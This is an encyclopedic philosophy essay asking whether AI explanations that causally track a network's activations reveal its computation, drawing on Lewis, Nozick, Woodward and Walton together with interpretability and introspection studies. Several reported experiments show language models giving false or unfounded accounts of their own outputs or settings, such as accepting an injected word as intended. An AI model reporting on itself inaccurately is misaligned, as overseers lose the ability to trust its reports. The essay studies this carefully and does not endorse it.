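# Whether explanations that causally track a model's internals reveal its computation

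## Tracking a computation and revealing it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure sets the numbers that govern those steps, so the people who build a network often can't say why it gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore produce explanations, such as a picture showing which parts of a photograph mattered or a description in words of what happened inside the network. Many of these explanations depend on the network's internal states, in the sense that different states would have led to a different explanation. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this dependence is enough for an explanation to reveal the computation.

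### Activations and interventions

A network consists of small units, or neurons, usually arranged in layers. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through something that works like a threshold. The output goes to the next layer. Training fixes the weights, which then stay the same for every input, but the values passing through the network change with the input. An *activation* is the set of numbers a network computes at a given layer while processing an input, and so its internal state at that point. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the network as an algorithm that transforms activations step by step, with different parts responsible for different steps.

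Activations are numbers in a computer's memory, so a researcher can overwrite them. In an *intervention*, a researcher sets an internal state to a chosen value and observes what changes downstream. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations of Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 language model from Anthropic, while it processed text in capital letters. Lindsey subtracted the activations for a control text and added the difference to the model's activations in a separate conversation about whether it noticed any injected "thoughts". The model reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting. Even with the best choice of layer and strength, the model made such reports in only about 20% of trials. Unlike a passive recording, which shows only that two things go together, an intervention tests *counterfactual dependence*, meaning whether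 B would have been different had A been different.

One especially common kind of explanation is a *saliency map*, a picture that shows the estimated influence of each part of an input on the model's output. For a photograph that a network labels "dog", the brightest patches might cover the ears and muzzle.

A *chain of thought* is the text a language model writes before its final answer and can use to reach that answer. For example, a model asked when a train arrives might write down the departure time and the journey time, then add them.

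### Tracking, use and faithfulness

Researchers often ask for a causal connection between a model and its explanation. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), for example, counts a self-report as introspection only if its content has a relevant causal connection to the model's internal states. But "causally connected" can mean several things.

Saying that an explanation is causally connected to a model's computation can mean that the explanation *tracks* the model's internals, so that its content would have been different if the internal states had been different. It can also mean that the model *uses* the explanation, so that a different explanation would have led to a different answer. People often also take it to mean that the explanation is *faithful*, so that what it says about the causes of an output is true of the process that produced the output.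 But an explanation can track the internals or be used by the model without being faithful.

An explanation can track a model's internal states, influence its output, or be true, and each can hold without the other two. Lindsey gives a good example of tracking alone. When Lindsey typed the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply, the model called the word an accident in its next turn. When Lindsey also injected a "bread" pattern into the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account therefore varied with its internal states. But the account had no influence on the word, which was already in the reply, and it was false, because Lindsey had put the word there. Lindsey takes the result as evidence that the model consults its earlier activations, which seems right, but here consulting them led to a false account of what produced the output.

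A model's answer can depend on an explanation that its internals did not produce. Suppose a researcher deletes a model's chain of thought and pastes in "I checked the town's records, and the population is 40,000." The model answers 40,000, and it would have answered 60,000 if the researcher had pasted in that number instead. The text describes a check of the town's records that the model never made.

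An explanation can easily be faithful without causally tracking a model's internals. When asked what produced its last answer, a model may correctly reply that it was a language model based on the transformer, the standard design for such models. As Lindsey points out, a model can describe itself this way because of its training, without inspecting its own architecture. The reply would be the same whichever activations had led to the answer, and it came after the answer, so it can't have helped produce it.

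Terms vary between papers. Lindsey requires "grounding", meaning that a description must depend on the aspect of the internal state that it describes. Tracking is weaker, since the description can depend on some other internal state. *Don't Ask* (2026) shows how much the two can differ. It had language models rate their own states on a numerical scale. Steering the activations along emotion-related directions moved the ratings as expected, so the ratings did depend on the internals. But asking the question disturbed the state being rated, and the ratings mostly reflected the state after the question, so they were unreliable measures of the state before it.

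In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) use "faithfulness" to mean a match between a model's reports and its behaviour. They trained a language model to choose between products on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with hidden numerical preferences over five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. They then asked the model to state these preferences and compared its answers with the preferences inferred from its choices. Partway through training, the model's choices followed the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated preferences hardly matched those inferred from its choices (0.25). Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although they had not trained the model to report anything.

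A report can match a model's behaviour even when different parts of the network produce the two. So Atkinson and colleagues also estimated how much each component of some newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution were more similar in models that reported accurately (0.34 on average, against 0.08), which suggests a shared source. However, all the accurate models in this comparison were based on the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the checkpoints.

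An explanation that is true and tracks a model's internals may still give a reader little information. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which tampering with a model makes the numbers in a hidden state larger, and a feature sensitive to large numbers directly raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The sentence would be reliable and would track the internals. The paper uses the case to argue that accuracy and covariation don't show that a model represents its own state as such. A simpler problem is that someone reading the sentence can't learn from it what the model was computing.

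### What "the computation" could mean

A reader might want to find out at least three things. The first is the input–output function, which gives the output for each input. The second is the algorithm, the steps that lead from input to output. The third is the particular run, meaning what happened on one occasion, with one input, on one machine.

Two toy networks show how different algorithms can compute the same function. Both take three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each of which is 0 (off) or 1 (on). AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 when at least one is. A single neuron with weights of 1 computes AND if its threshold is 1.5 and OR if its threshold is 0.5.

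Network 1 computes *h* = *a* AND *b*, then *y* = *h* OR *c*.

Network 2 computes *p* = *a* OR *c* and *q* = *b* OR *c*, then *y* = *p* AND *q*.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Network 1: *h* | Network 1: *y* | Network 2: *p* | Network 2: *q* | Network 2: *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 1 | **0** |
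| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The outputs agree in every row, because (*a* AND *b*) OR *c* is logically equivalent to (*a* OR *c*) AND (*b* OR *c*). Nobody could tell the networks apart by comparing their outputs on the same inputs.

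The networks' internal values differ in more than name. For the inputs 001 and 110, *p* and *q* are both 1, but *h* is 0 for 001 and 1 for 110, so *p* and *q* alone don't determine *h*. Interventions also affect the networks differently. With the input 000, setting *h* to 1 switches Network 1's output on, but setting *p* to 1 leaves Network 2's output off because *q* is still 0. With the input 111, setting *h* to 0 leaves Network 1's output on because *c* is on, but setting *p* to 0 switches Network 2's output off.

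Trained networks also differ in this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Small changes to the training settings and random starting weights led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms from the same data, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares two networks of noisy units, a four-unit network whose signals loop back and a chain whose signals only travel forward. At the delay where an experimenter reads the output, the two respond to every input with identical probabilities, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording from one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. In some networks of this kind, however, if several units are not recorded, recordings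 of any length reflect only the product of those units' reliabilities, which leaves part of the mechanism undetermined.

The assumption that a network has exactly one algorithm may also be wrong. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested two candidate algorithms against a single small trained network and found perfect implementations of each in several places. We stipulate the algorithm for the toy pair, but which algorithm a real network ran may have no unique answer until we define what counts as running one.

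### Three kinds of transparency, and opacity

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides knowledge of a computing system into three kinds. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm the system carries out. The name is a little misleading, since it could suggest knowledge of the input–output function. Someone who knew only the two output columns of the table would lack functional transparency for both networks. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how code realises the algorithm. Network 1 would run the same algorithm whether a programmer wrote AND as a neuron with a threshold or as the product of the two inputs. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware. Creel's example is a balloon-borne telescope. Cosmic rays can flip bits in its electronics, and studying the algorithm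 or the code would not reveal this.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. For instance, cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate but missed coding errors until a team compared the packages' results.

Creel's treatment of LIME is more contentious. LIME explains one decision of a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) by fitting a much simpler model to the classifier's behaviour around that decision. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel concedes that the diagnostic system actually weighs hundreds or thousands of tiny factors, but counts the list as a partial form of functional transparency because it identifies features that matter to the decision. The toy pair gives a reason to doubt this. LIME queries a system from the outside, so with the same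 queries it would have to give the same explanation for Network 1 and Network 2. Even if it helps a doctor, it can't help anyone find out which of the two algorithms ran.

Creel uses *opacity* to mean simply a lack of transparency. Philosophers have analysed the notion in several ways, and Raleigh and Knoks (2025) devote an article to it, *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the elements the person could cite to explain what the system does. He also observes that engineers who have every weight and activation of a large network typically still can't understand or predict its behaviour, so a system can be opaque even to someone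 with complete information about it.

*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts can't tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is training-opaque when they can't say how its training data led to its weights. To find the sources of each, Søgaard starts with a simple model that people understand, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if–then rules), and adds one property of neural networks at a time. A small tree stays understandable with continuous values or nonlinear rules, but not when it grows to a million branches. Søgaard concludes that size is enough to produce inference-opacity, and that training-opacity comes from learning in small batches whose order affects the result.

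Søgaard's diagnosis of inference-opacity, the difficulty of knowing why a network gave a certain answer, implies that an explanation can track a network's internals perfectly without revealing its computation to a human reader. Everything that happens when a network processes an input is explicit, so a researcher could in principle print it all out, and the printout would contain nothing false. For Network 1, the printout would contain five digits and anyone could follow it, but for a large language model it would contain billions of numbers, and no human reader could tell from them which computation took place.

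### Four positions

An explanation is *transparent* when a reader can tell from it which computation took place, but accounts differ on what this requires. The most permissive, which draws on David Lewis's account of seeing, requires only that the explanation track the model's internal states, meaning that it would have varied suitably across a range of different states. A stricter account draws on Kendall Walton's work on photographs. *Generative AI and photographic transparency* recounts his view that what a photograph shows does not depend on what the photographer believed. This account adds that things a reader easily confuses when relying on the explanation must really be alike. Many interpretability researchers want the explanation to match the steps of the computation, and the theory of causal abstraction makes this requirement precise by comparing the effects of interventions. Others,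 including Fleisher (2022) in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, tie transparency to understanding, so that an explanation reveals a computation only if the reader comes to understand that computation.

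## The view that tracking is enough

People learn about many things through something else that varies with them. A driver can learn the fuel level from a gauge because the needle would have pointed elsewhere if the level had been different. The needle doesn't need to resemble the fuel. Eyesight seems to work similarly. If dependence is all that connects our visual experience with the world, it is hard to see why an explanation of a neural network should need more than a suitable dependence on the network's activations.

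### Lewis on seeing

In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (1980), Lewis asked how much of ordinary vision is essential to seeing. His first answer was that someone sees if and only if the scene before their eyes causes a matching visual experience. An experience matches the scene to the extent that its content is correct, and its content is roughly the belief it would produce in almost anyone who had it. Matching doesn't mean resemblance, since nothing in the brain looks like a tree.

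Lewis then gave counterexamples to this answer. In one, a blind person has electrodes in their brain that produce the experience of a certain landscape whenever the electrodes are on. A light meter on the person's head switches them on when the average brightness of the scene passes a threshold. By chance, the person is facing such a landscape, and it is bright enough to switch the electrodes on. The scene causes a matching experience, but the person doesn't see it.

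Lewis thinks a blind person could see with a prosthetic eye, in which a small television camera feeds a computer and the computer stimulates the brain to produce experiences that match the scene. That mechanism is odd too, so oddness isn't the problem. How often a mechanism works doesn't matter either. If a loose wire lets the prosthetic eye function only now and then, the person still sees whenever the wire makes contact.

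What matters is what would have happened with other scenes. A bright beach would have given the person with the light meter the same landscape experience, and a dim room would have given them none. The prosthetic eye would have produced an experience of a beach or of a room. So Lewis requires a large class of possible scenes, divided into many subclasses that don't overlap, which meets two conditions:

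- *Matching*: any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it.
- *Discrimination*: any two scenes from different subclasses would cause different experiences.

Lewis adds the discrimination condition because all pitch-dark scenes would cause the same, perfectly correct experience of darkness. Both conditions come in degrees. The class can be larger or smaller, there can be more or fewer subclasses, and the match can be closer or looser, so some cases will be borderline.

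If we replace scenes with activations and the experience with an explanation, we get a fairly attractive account of transparency. On this account, an explanation reveals a computation if it is correct about the actual activations, and if many other activations would each have produced a different and equally correct explanation. As with the prosthetic eye, it doesn't matter whether a machine produces the explanation or how that machine works.

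### The censor

In Lewis's hardest case, a person's eye works perfectly and their experience matches the scene. A censor stands by, ready to produce the same experience by other means if the scene were different in any way, but never has to act. Lewis denies that this person sees, because they would have had the same experience whatever was in front of them and so can't discriminate anything by sight.

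Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, disagrees. A different scene would have produced a different signal at some intermediate stage, such as the optic nerve. A different signal, arriving after the censor had checked the scene and found nothing to correct, would have produced a different experience. Le Catt calls this stepwise dependence and thinks it is enough for seeing, even though the experience doesn't depend on the scene overall, because the censor would have intervened if the scene had been different.

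Something similar could happen with an AI system. Suppose a lender uses a network to assess loan applications, and a second program turns the network's activations at layer 20 into a one-sentence explanation. A monitor checks the activations at layer 10. If they show that the network is using the applicant's income, the monitor does nothing. Otherwise, it replaces the explanation with "The model used the applicant's income." For one application, the network does use income, and the second program correctly reports this.

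If a researcher altered layer 20, the explanation would change, and the researcher might conclude that it tracks the internals. But altering layer 10 so that the network weighed something else would leave the explanation unchanged. The applicant would have read the same explanation even if the network had weighed their postcode. Le Catt may be right that a good process produced the explanation, but transparency concerns what a reader can tell, and Lewis's verdict on that seems correct.

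Lewis's conditions were too permissive in another case. He had described a wizard whose spell makes a viewer have a random hallucination that happens to match the scene. Lewis took this as a clear case of not seeing. In a postscript that Noe and Thompson (2002) reprint in *Vision and Mind*, he admits that the case met his conditions for seeing, because plenty of ordinary scenes without the wizard would have caused matching experiences. He therefore also lets other considerations count, such as an abnormal mechanism or a low chance of a match. One of them, which he credits to John Bigelow, is the Island Effect, in which the actual scene produces a match but almost any slightly different scene would not have.

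Lewis thinks the Island Effect can cast doubt on a clear case of seeing but can't by itself disqualify it. The effect seems more serious for explanations of networks. A method might describe activations correctly for thousands of ordinary inputs but fail for nearly every input similar to the strange one being investigated. If it described the strange input correctly, that would be luck, and its good record on ordinary inputs would make this hard to notice.

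### Knowledge and explanation

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, builds a theory of knowledge on a similar idea. A person knows that *p* when four conditions hold:

1. *p* is true.
2. The person believes that *p*.
3. If *p* were false, the person would not believe it (*sensitivity*).
4. If *p* were true, the person would believe it (*adherence*).

Adherence covers situations slightly different from the actual one, so it can fail even when *p* is true and the person believes it. Nozick imagines someone floating in a tank while psychologists stimulate their brain, which makes them believe they are in a tank. The belief is true, and the person's situation is part of its cause. It is also sensitive, because they wouldn't have it outside the tank. But the psychologists could easily have given them some other belief, so adherence fails, and they don't know that they are in a tank.

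Nozick's conditions apply naturally to someone reading an explanation. Suppose an explanation leads a reader to believe that unit *h* in Network 1 was on. Sensitivity requires that the explanation would not have led them to believe this if *h* had been off. Adherence requires that it would still have led them to believe this in a slightly different run with *h* on, for instance with the input 111 instead of 110. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* applies the sensitivity condition to the reasons for the belief instead of the belief itself, and requires that those reasons would not exist if the belief were false. A reader with no other access to the network has only the explanation as a reason.

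Nozick says that a belief that meets his conditions "tracks" the truth. That kind of tracking is harder to achieve than the kind that relates a text to a network's activations, because a text can vary with the activations without leading anyone to believe anything about them.

In the theory of knowledge, Nozick describes a case similar to the censor. A grandmother sees her grandson running around and believes he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and lied to her, so she would have believed it anyway. She still seems to know that he is well. Nozick therefore asks what she would have believed by the *same method*, which is looking at him. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, replies that nothing settles how broadly to define a method. The loan example has the same problem. If the applicant's method is reading whatever explanation the lender sends,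 the monitor makes it insensitive. If the method is reading explanations that come from layer 20, it is sensitive, but the applicant can't tell whether theirs came from there.

The philosopher James Woodward's theory also relies on counterfactuals, holding that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An explanation of why a variable *Y* has the value *y* gives the actual value *x* of another variable *X* and a generalisation that connects the two. The generalisation must be at least roughly true and must give *y* for *x*. It must also correctly give a different value of *Y* for some other value that an intervention could give *X* without changing *Y*'s other causes. For Network 1 with the input 110, this explanation meets the conditions: "The output is on whenever *h* or *c* is on. Here *h* was on and *c* was off, so with *h* off the output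 would have been off."

Philosophers who apply this account to AI have mostly let *X* be the system's input and *Y* its output. An applicant would then learn a rule that links income to approval. This tells them more than learning only that a certain higher income would have been enough, since a single counterfactual gives little idea of what would happen in other cases. That standard seems sensible for applicants, but the two toy networks follow the same input–output rule, so only an explanation that answers what-if questions about the internal units could distinguish them.

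Woodward's account also supports the tracking view less than it might seem to, because it requires an explanation to *state* how one thing depends on another. Tracking only requires the explanation itself to depend on the internals. The report "*h* was on" could track *h* perfectly without telling a reader what *h* does to the output.

### A language model's report of its temperature

Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, apply the idea of dependence to what language models write about themselves. Their definition of introspection requires a causal connection between the internal state and the report, and it requires the report to be accurate. They discuss two examples, both from Google's Gemini models.

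In the example Comsa and Shanahan reject, a model wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. They attribute this description to imitation of human writers. The example they accept involves *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model had no direct access to the setting. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, observed that this was simple and factual, and concluded that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and concluded that its temperature was high. The temperature affected the sentence, which affected the report, so the report was causally linked to the temperature.

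In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this definition is too weak. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person then correctly says they have a fever, the definition counts this as introspection. Song and colleagues propose instead that an introspective process must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

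They also tested whether four models from OpenAI and Google could report their own temperature, at settings from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second test, models judging their own temperature did no better than chance, and no better than other models that saw the same request and sentence.

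The thermometer objection matters more for introspection than for transparency. A patient and a nurse can both learn the patient's temperature by reading a thermometer. Likewise, someone who wants to know what a model computed doesn't need the model to have private access to the answer. The test results are a bigger problem for supporters of the tracking view, because changing the model's temperature usually didn't change its report. That is very poor discrimination by Lewis's standard, so the example probably isn't a good case of tracking.

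Temperature is also an odd thing to ask about, because an operator sets it and it affects how the system picks a word after the network has scored the options. Even a perfect report of it would not explain how the network arrived at the scores. Lindsey would exclude these reports for a different reason. He requires the causal path from state to report to stay inside the model, and here it runs through a sentence the model has already written.

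### Four cases against bare dependence

Lewis, Nozick and Woodward all require more than dependence. Four cases count against the simpler claim that an explanation reveals a network's computation as long as it depends on the network's internals. That claim is tempting when an intervention on the network changes its explanation.

A checksum is a short code computed from a long list of numbers so that almost any change to the list changes the code. Suppose a tool computes a checksum of all a network's activations and displays it as the explanation of each answer. For practical purposes, any difference in the activations would change the code. But the checksum lacks *readability*, because someone who reads "7f3a91c2" can't tell from it what the network did. At most, they can compare two codes to find out whether two runs were the same.

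**A complete printout.** As Søgaard's account of opacity implies, a printout of a large model's activations can track them perfectly and still be unreadable. Adding the weights makes it no easier to read. A reader could then answer any of Woodward's what-if questions by changing a number and recalculating what follows, but wouldn't know which numbers to change. Woodward discusses a pigeon that pecks at anything red. It is true that the pigeon pecked because it saw something scarlet, but it is more helpful to know that it pecked because it saw something red. The printout similarly gives every exact value, and the reader has to work out which differences matter. Like the checksum, the printout is unreadable, but it still contains the information that the checksum loses.

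Suppose a lamp lights up when one particular activation passes a threshold. The lamp depends directly on the network, and a reader who knows what it is connected to can read it easily. But it has only two states, like the electrodes in Lewis's light-meter case, so it lacks *richness*. With the input 110, a lamp on *h* in Network 1 and a lamp on *p* in Network 2 would both light. Someone who saw only a lit lamp, without knowing which network it belonged to, couldn't tell which algorithm had run. More lamps would help, but a lamp for every activation in a large model would be as unreadable as the printout.

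**A common cause.** Suppose a separate program reads the inputs *a* and *b*, and prints "*h* is on" when both are on and "*h* is off" otherwise. Its output is correct for Network 1 in all eight rows of the table, but the program has no connection to *h*. If a researcher switches *h* on while the input is 000, the program still prints "*h* is off". If it were run alongside Network 2, which has no such unit, it would still print "*h* is on" whenever *a* and *b* were on. The report and the state match only because both depend on the input, so the report lacks *direct dependence*.

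Lewis has a similar example. A computer predicts a person's random hallucinations from their earlier brain states and lights up a screen in front of them to match. The person's experience always matches the screen, but they don't see the screen. In one sense, if the screen had been different, the experience would have been different too, because a different screen would have had to come from different brain states. This argument reasons from a changed effect back to a changed cause. Lewis calls that backtracking and doesn't accept it as evidence of causal dependence. The common-cause program therefore doesn't, strictly speaking, track *h*, though it seems to if one relies on correlations.

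Interventions can detect the difference because they change an internal state without changing the input. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) compares a model's reports in ordinary runs with its reports in runs where its internal states have been artificially changed. It also varies the position of the change to see whether the reports follow it.

Common-cause reports can still be useful. Barrington points out that someone who sees lightning nearby can know they are about to hear thunder, although the thunder has no effect on their belief. Similarly, someone who reads the program's output can know that *h* is on, provided they already know the network is Network 1 and is working normally. The report will be wrong exactly when the network has a fault or runs an unexpected algorithm, and people especially want an explanation in those cases.

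### A reader who holds the code

A supporter of the tracking view could reply that the checksum and the printout are unreadable only to someone who doesn't know the code, so whether an explanation is transparent depends on the reader. Lewis leaves room for this reply. He considers someone whose visual experiences never match the scene but differ from it in a systematic way that the person has learned to decode, and he doesn't rule out that this person sees.

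The reply works well for small systems. Network 1 has only eight possible inputs, so a reader could keep a list of eight checksums and look up what happened each time. Such a list soon becomes impossible as networks grow. A network with 300 on-off units has up to 2³⁰⁰ internal states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The printout is more promising because researchers can analyse it with computers, and much interpretability research does this.

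A problem with the relativised standard is that the code may supply most of the information about the computation. In a simple layered network with fixed weights, the activations of the first layer determine all the later ones. A reader who had the weights and a computer could therefore reconstruct a whole run from a list of first-layer activations. By the relativised standard, the list would be a transparent explanation of the run, even though it contains none of the later steps and the reader would rely mostly on the weights to find out which computation took place.

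The reader also needs a reason to trust the code. Barrington describes a patient whose doctor offers a test that a mass of evidence has discredited. Through an extraordinary series of coincidences, the evidence is misleading and the test is extremely accurate. If the patient takes the test anyway and believes the result, the belief meets all of Nozick's conditions, but the patient hardly seems to know that they have the disease. Similarly, a reader who decodes activations with a method that all the evidence counts against doesn't find out what the network did, even if the method happens to be perfect. So the reader needs evidence that the explanation tracks the network, and usually can't get it from the explanation alone.

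### Matching a text to a computation

A supporter could instead return to Lewis's full account, which never relied on dependence alone. The checksum gives almost nobody any belief about the network, so it has no content that could match. The lamp fails the discrimination condition or barely meets it. The common-cause program does not causally depend on *h*. That account therefore handles three of the four cases without appealing to special readers.

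The printout is a harder case. A reader would correctly believe that one unit had the value 0.37, another had the value −1.2, and so on. Different activations would have produced a different printout that was also correct. So the printout meets both of Lewis's conditions for the individual numbers. To exclude it, we have to require that the explanation match the *computation*, and Lewis's account of vision doesn't explain what it would mean for a text to do that.

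Lewis could leave matching fairly loose because human vision is so uniform. Almost everyone who has the visual experience of a tree in front of them comes to believe that a tree is there, but an engineer and a loan applicant may form very different beliefs when they read "The model weighed the applicant's income." We can also check what we see, for instance by touching the tree. Nobody can check whether a network weighed someone's income until someone specifies which activations, with which effects, would count as weighing it. Researchers who train models to put activations into words face the same difficulty. Even correct content may not be enough for something like sight. Walton imagined a machine that prints accurate descriptions of whatever is in front of it, but denied that its readers see the scene.

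The toy networks show that whether an explanation matches a computation can depend on how a match is defined. On the input 110, the sentence "The network checked whether *a* and *b* were both on" describes exactly what *h* does in Network 1. Network 2 has no such unit, since *p* and *q* both take *c* into account. But *c* was off in this run, so *p* equaled *a* and *q* equaled *b*, and the output unit, by combining *p* and *q*, in effect checked whether *a* and *b* were both on. The sentence therefore matches both networks if it only has to fit what happened in this run, but it matches only Network 1 if a match requires a unit that is on for exactly those inputs in which *a* and *b* are both on. Lewis's theory gives no reason to prefer either definition, but a reader who wants to know which algorithm ran needs the stricter one.

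## The view that an explanation must preserve similarities, as photographs do

Walton's description machine detects the light from a scene, so a different scene would have produced a different printout. He denies that people who read the printout see the scene, based on a theory about photographs on which seeing requires more than this dependence.

### Photographs and paintings

Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, argued that photographs are transparent, by which he meant that we literally see things through them. Someone who looks at an old snapshot of their great-grandfather sees the man himself, much as they might have seen him in a mirror. The argument goes roughly like this:

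1. We see things through windows, glasses, mirrors and telescopes, as well as with the naked eye.
2. A closed-circuit television does much the same job as a mirror. Live broadcasts are much like closed-circuit television, and recordings and photographs are much like live broadcasts. Seeing doesn't obviously stop at any point in this series.
3. So, unless someone can find such a point, we see things through photographs.
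4. A photograph depends on the scene whatever the photographer believes about it. A painting from life also depends on the scene, but only because the scene affects what the painter believes.
5. To see something, we need an experience that depends on it without depending on anyone's beliefs about it.
6. So we don't see things through paintings.

Pepp, in *On Pictorially Mediated Mind-Object Relations*, points out that steps 1 to 3 are a challenge rather than a proof. Anyone who disagrees has to find a requirement on seeing that mirrors meet and photographs don't. Steps 4 and 5 matter more for explanations of AI systems, because they concern how information gets from a thing to a viewer.

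Hopkins, in *Factive Pictorial Experience*, gives the example of a reporter who sketches a trial. If the reporter is colour-blind, mistakes a woman for a man or hallucinates an extra stenographer, the sketch will contain the error. A camera in the same seat would have recorded the people who were really there, even if the photographer had made the same mistakes.

Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, credit the philosopher Gregory Currie with the phrase "natural dependence" for the way a photograph depends on its subject. P. D. Magnus, in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, quotes a later version of the condition from Walton. It holds that if the object changed while everyone's beliefs and other mental states stayed the same, the photograph would still change, whereas a painting would not, because the painter would still have the old beliefs.

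A photograph can depend naturally on its subject even when people make choices in producing it. Photographers choose where to point the camera, and whoever develops the film can bring out detail in the shadows while losing detail in the sunlight. Hopkins says such choices affect which information survives but don't add new information. Natural dependence also doesn't simply separate machine-made pictures from handmade ones. Walton allowed that an absent-minded doodle might be transparent, and Abell observes that painting over a photograph can break its dependence on its subject.

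Oliver Wendell Holmes described a practical advantage of this kind of dependence in 1859, in a passage that Magnus quotes. A viewer can learn from details in a photograph that nobody had noticed, including the photographer, whereas a drawing or painting contains only what the artist had already seen.

### The machine that prints descriptions

Natural dependence can't be enough for seeing, because Walton's machine has it. Nobody's beliefs about the scene come between the light and the text.

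Walton distinguishes pictures from descriptions by the mistakes people tend to make with them. When we rely on a verbal description, a house is "easily confused with a horse or a hearse", and a cat with a cot. When we look at things directly or in pictures, we are more likely to confuse a house with a barn or a woodshed, and a cat with a puppy. Words can look or sound alike for reasons that have nothing to do with the things they name, but things that look alike in pictures usually have something in common. Walton therefore adds a *similarity condition*, which requires that things people easily confuse through a medium really be alike.

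The condition concerns the kind of mistakes people make, not how often they make them. A clearly printed description may well cause fewer mistakes than a photograph of a foggy street. But someone who misreads the photograph will probably still be nearly right, mistaking a house for a barn, for example, while someone who misreads a letter or two of the description could end up believing almost anything. This seems a good reason to care about the condition, even for people not interested in what counts as seeing.

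A medium can meet either condition without the other:

| Medium | Natural dependence | Similarity condition |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic painting from life | No | Yes |
| Walton's description machine | Yes | No |
| Witness's written statement | No | No |

### Objections to seeing through photographs

Most of Walton's critics deny that we literally see through photographs. But someone who wants to know what a network computed needs a way to find out, whether or not it counts as seeing. So an objection to literal seeing may not undermine either of Walton's conditions.

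Edwin Martin called Walton's argument insufficient. Footprints and seismograph traces have mechanical causes, as photographs do, but nobody sees a bear by looking at its footprint or an earthquake by looking at a wavy line. And nobody sees the subject of a photograph so badly exposed that it shows no image.

Walton (1986), in *Looking Again through Photographs*, replied that several of Martin's examples would count against photographs only if they counted against every kind of perception, and that the others misunderstood the claim. He had introduced independence from human action as one restriction on seeing, to separate photographs from handmade pictures. He agreed that seeing needs other restrictions, which are notoriously hard to state. That seems fair, since he had already used the description machine to show that a mechanical cause isn't enough.

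Footprints are hardly an objection if the question is about access, because a tracker can learn a bear's size and direction from its prints without seeing the bear. In a 1984 note that Pepp quotes, Walton suggested that one could give up the word "see" and say that we are "in contact" with things through photographs, fossils and footprints, though not through drawings.

Seismographs raise a problem for access because different events can leave similar traces. A quarry blast and a small earthquake, for example, can move the ground under the instrument in similar ways. A reader who cares about the events therefore can't infer from similar ground movements that the events were similar. Likewise, two sets of activations may be numerically close although the network was doing different things.

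Currie and Noël Carroll argue that when we see something, we learn roughly where it is in relation to us. A viewer can't learn where Abraham Lincoln is from a photograph of him, so on their view the viewer doesn't see Lincoln through it. As Cohen and Meskin recount, Walton replied with the case of someone who looks at a carnation through a long series of mirrors. This person has no idea where the flower is, because they don't know how many mirrors there are or how they are angled, but surely sees it. Currie accepts that, on his view, the person doesn't see the flower. Moon adds the case of a boy who sees a fish in a creek but misjudges its depth, because he doesn't know that water makes things look shallower than they are.

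Yetter-Chappell (2017), in *Seeing through eyes, mirrors, shadows and pictures*, describes a person whose prosthetic eyes sit in a device strapped to their head and send signals wirelessly to their brain. One night a friend steals the eyes and leaves them on a kitchen table. In the morning the person sees a kitchen, without knowing where it is. It would be very odd to say that they had gone blind.

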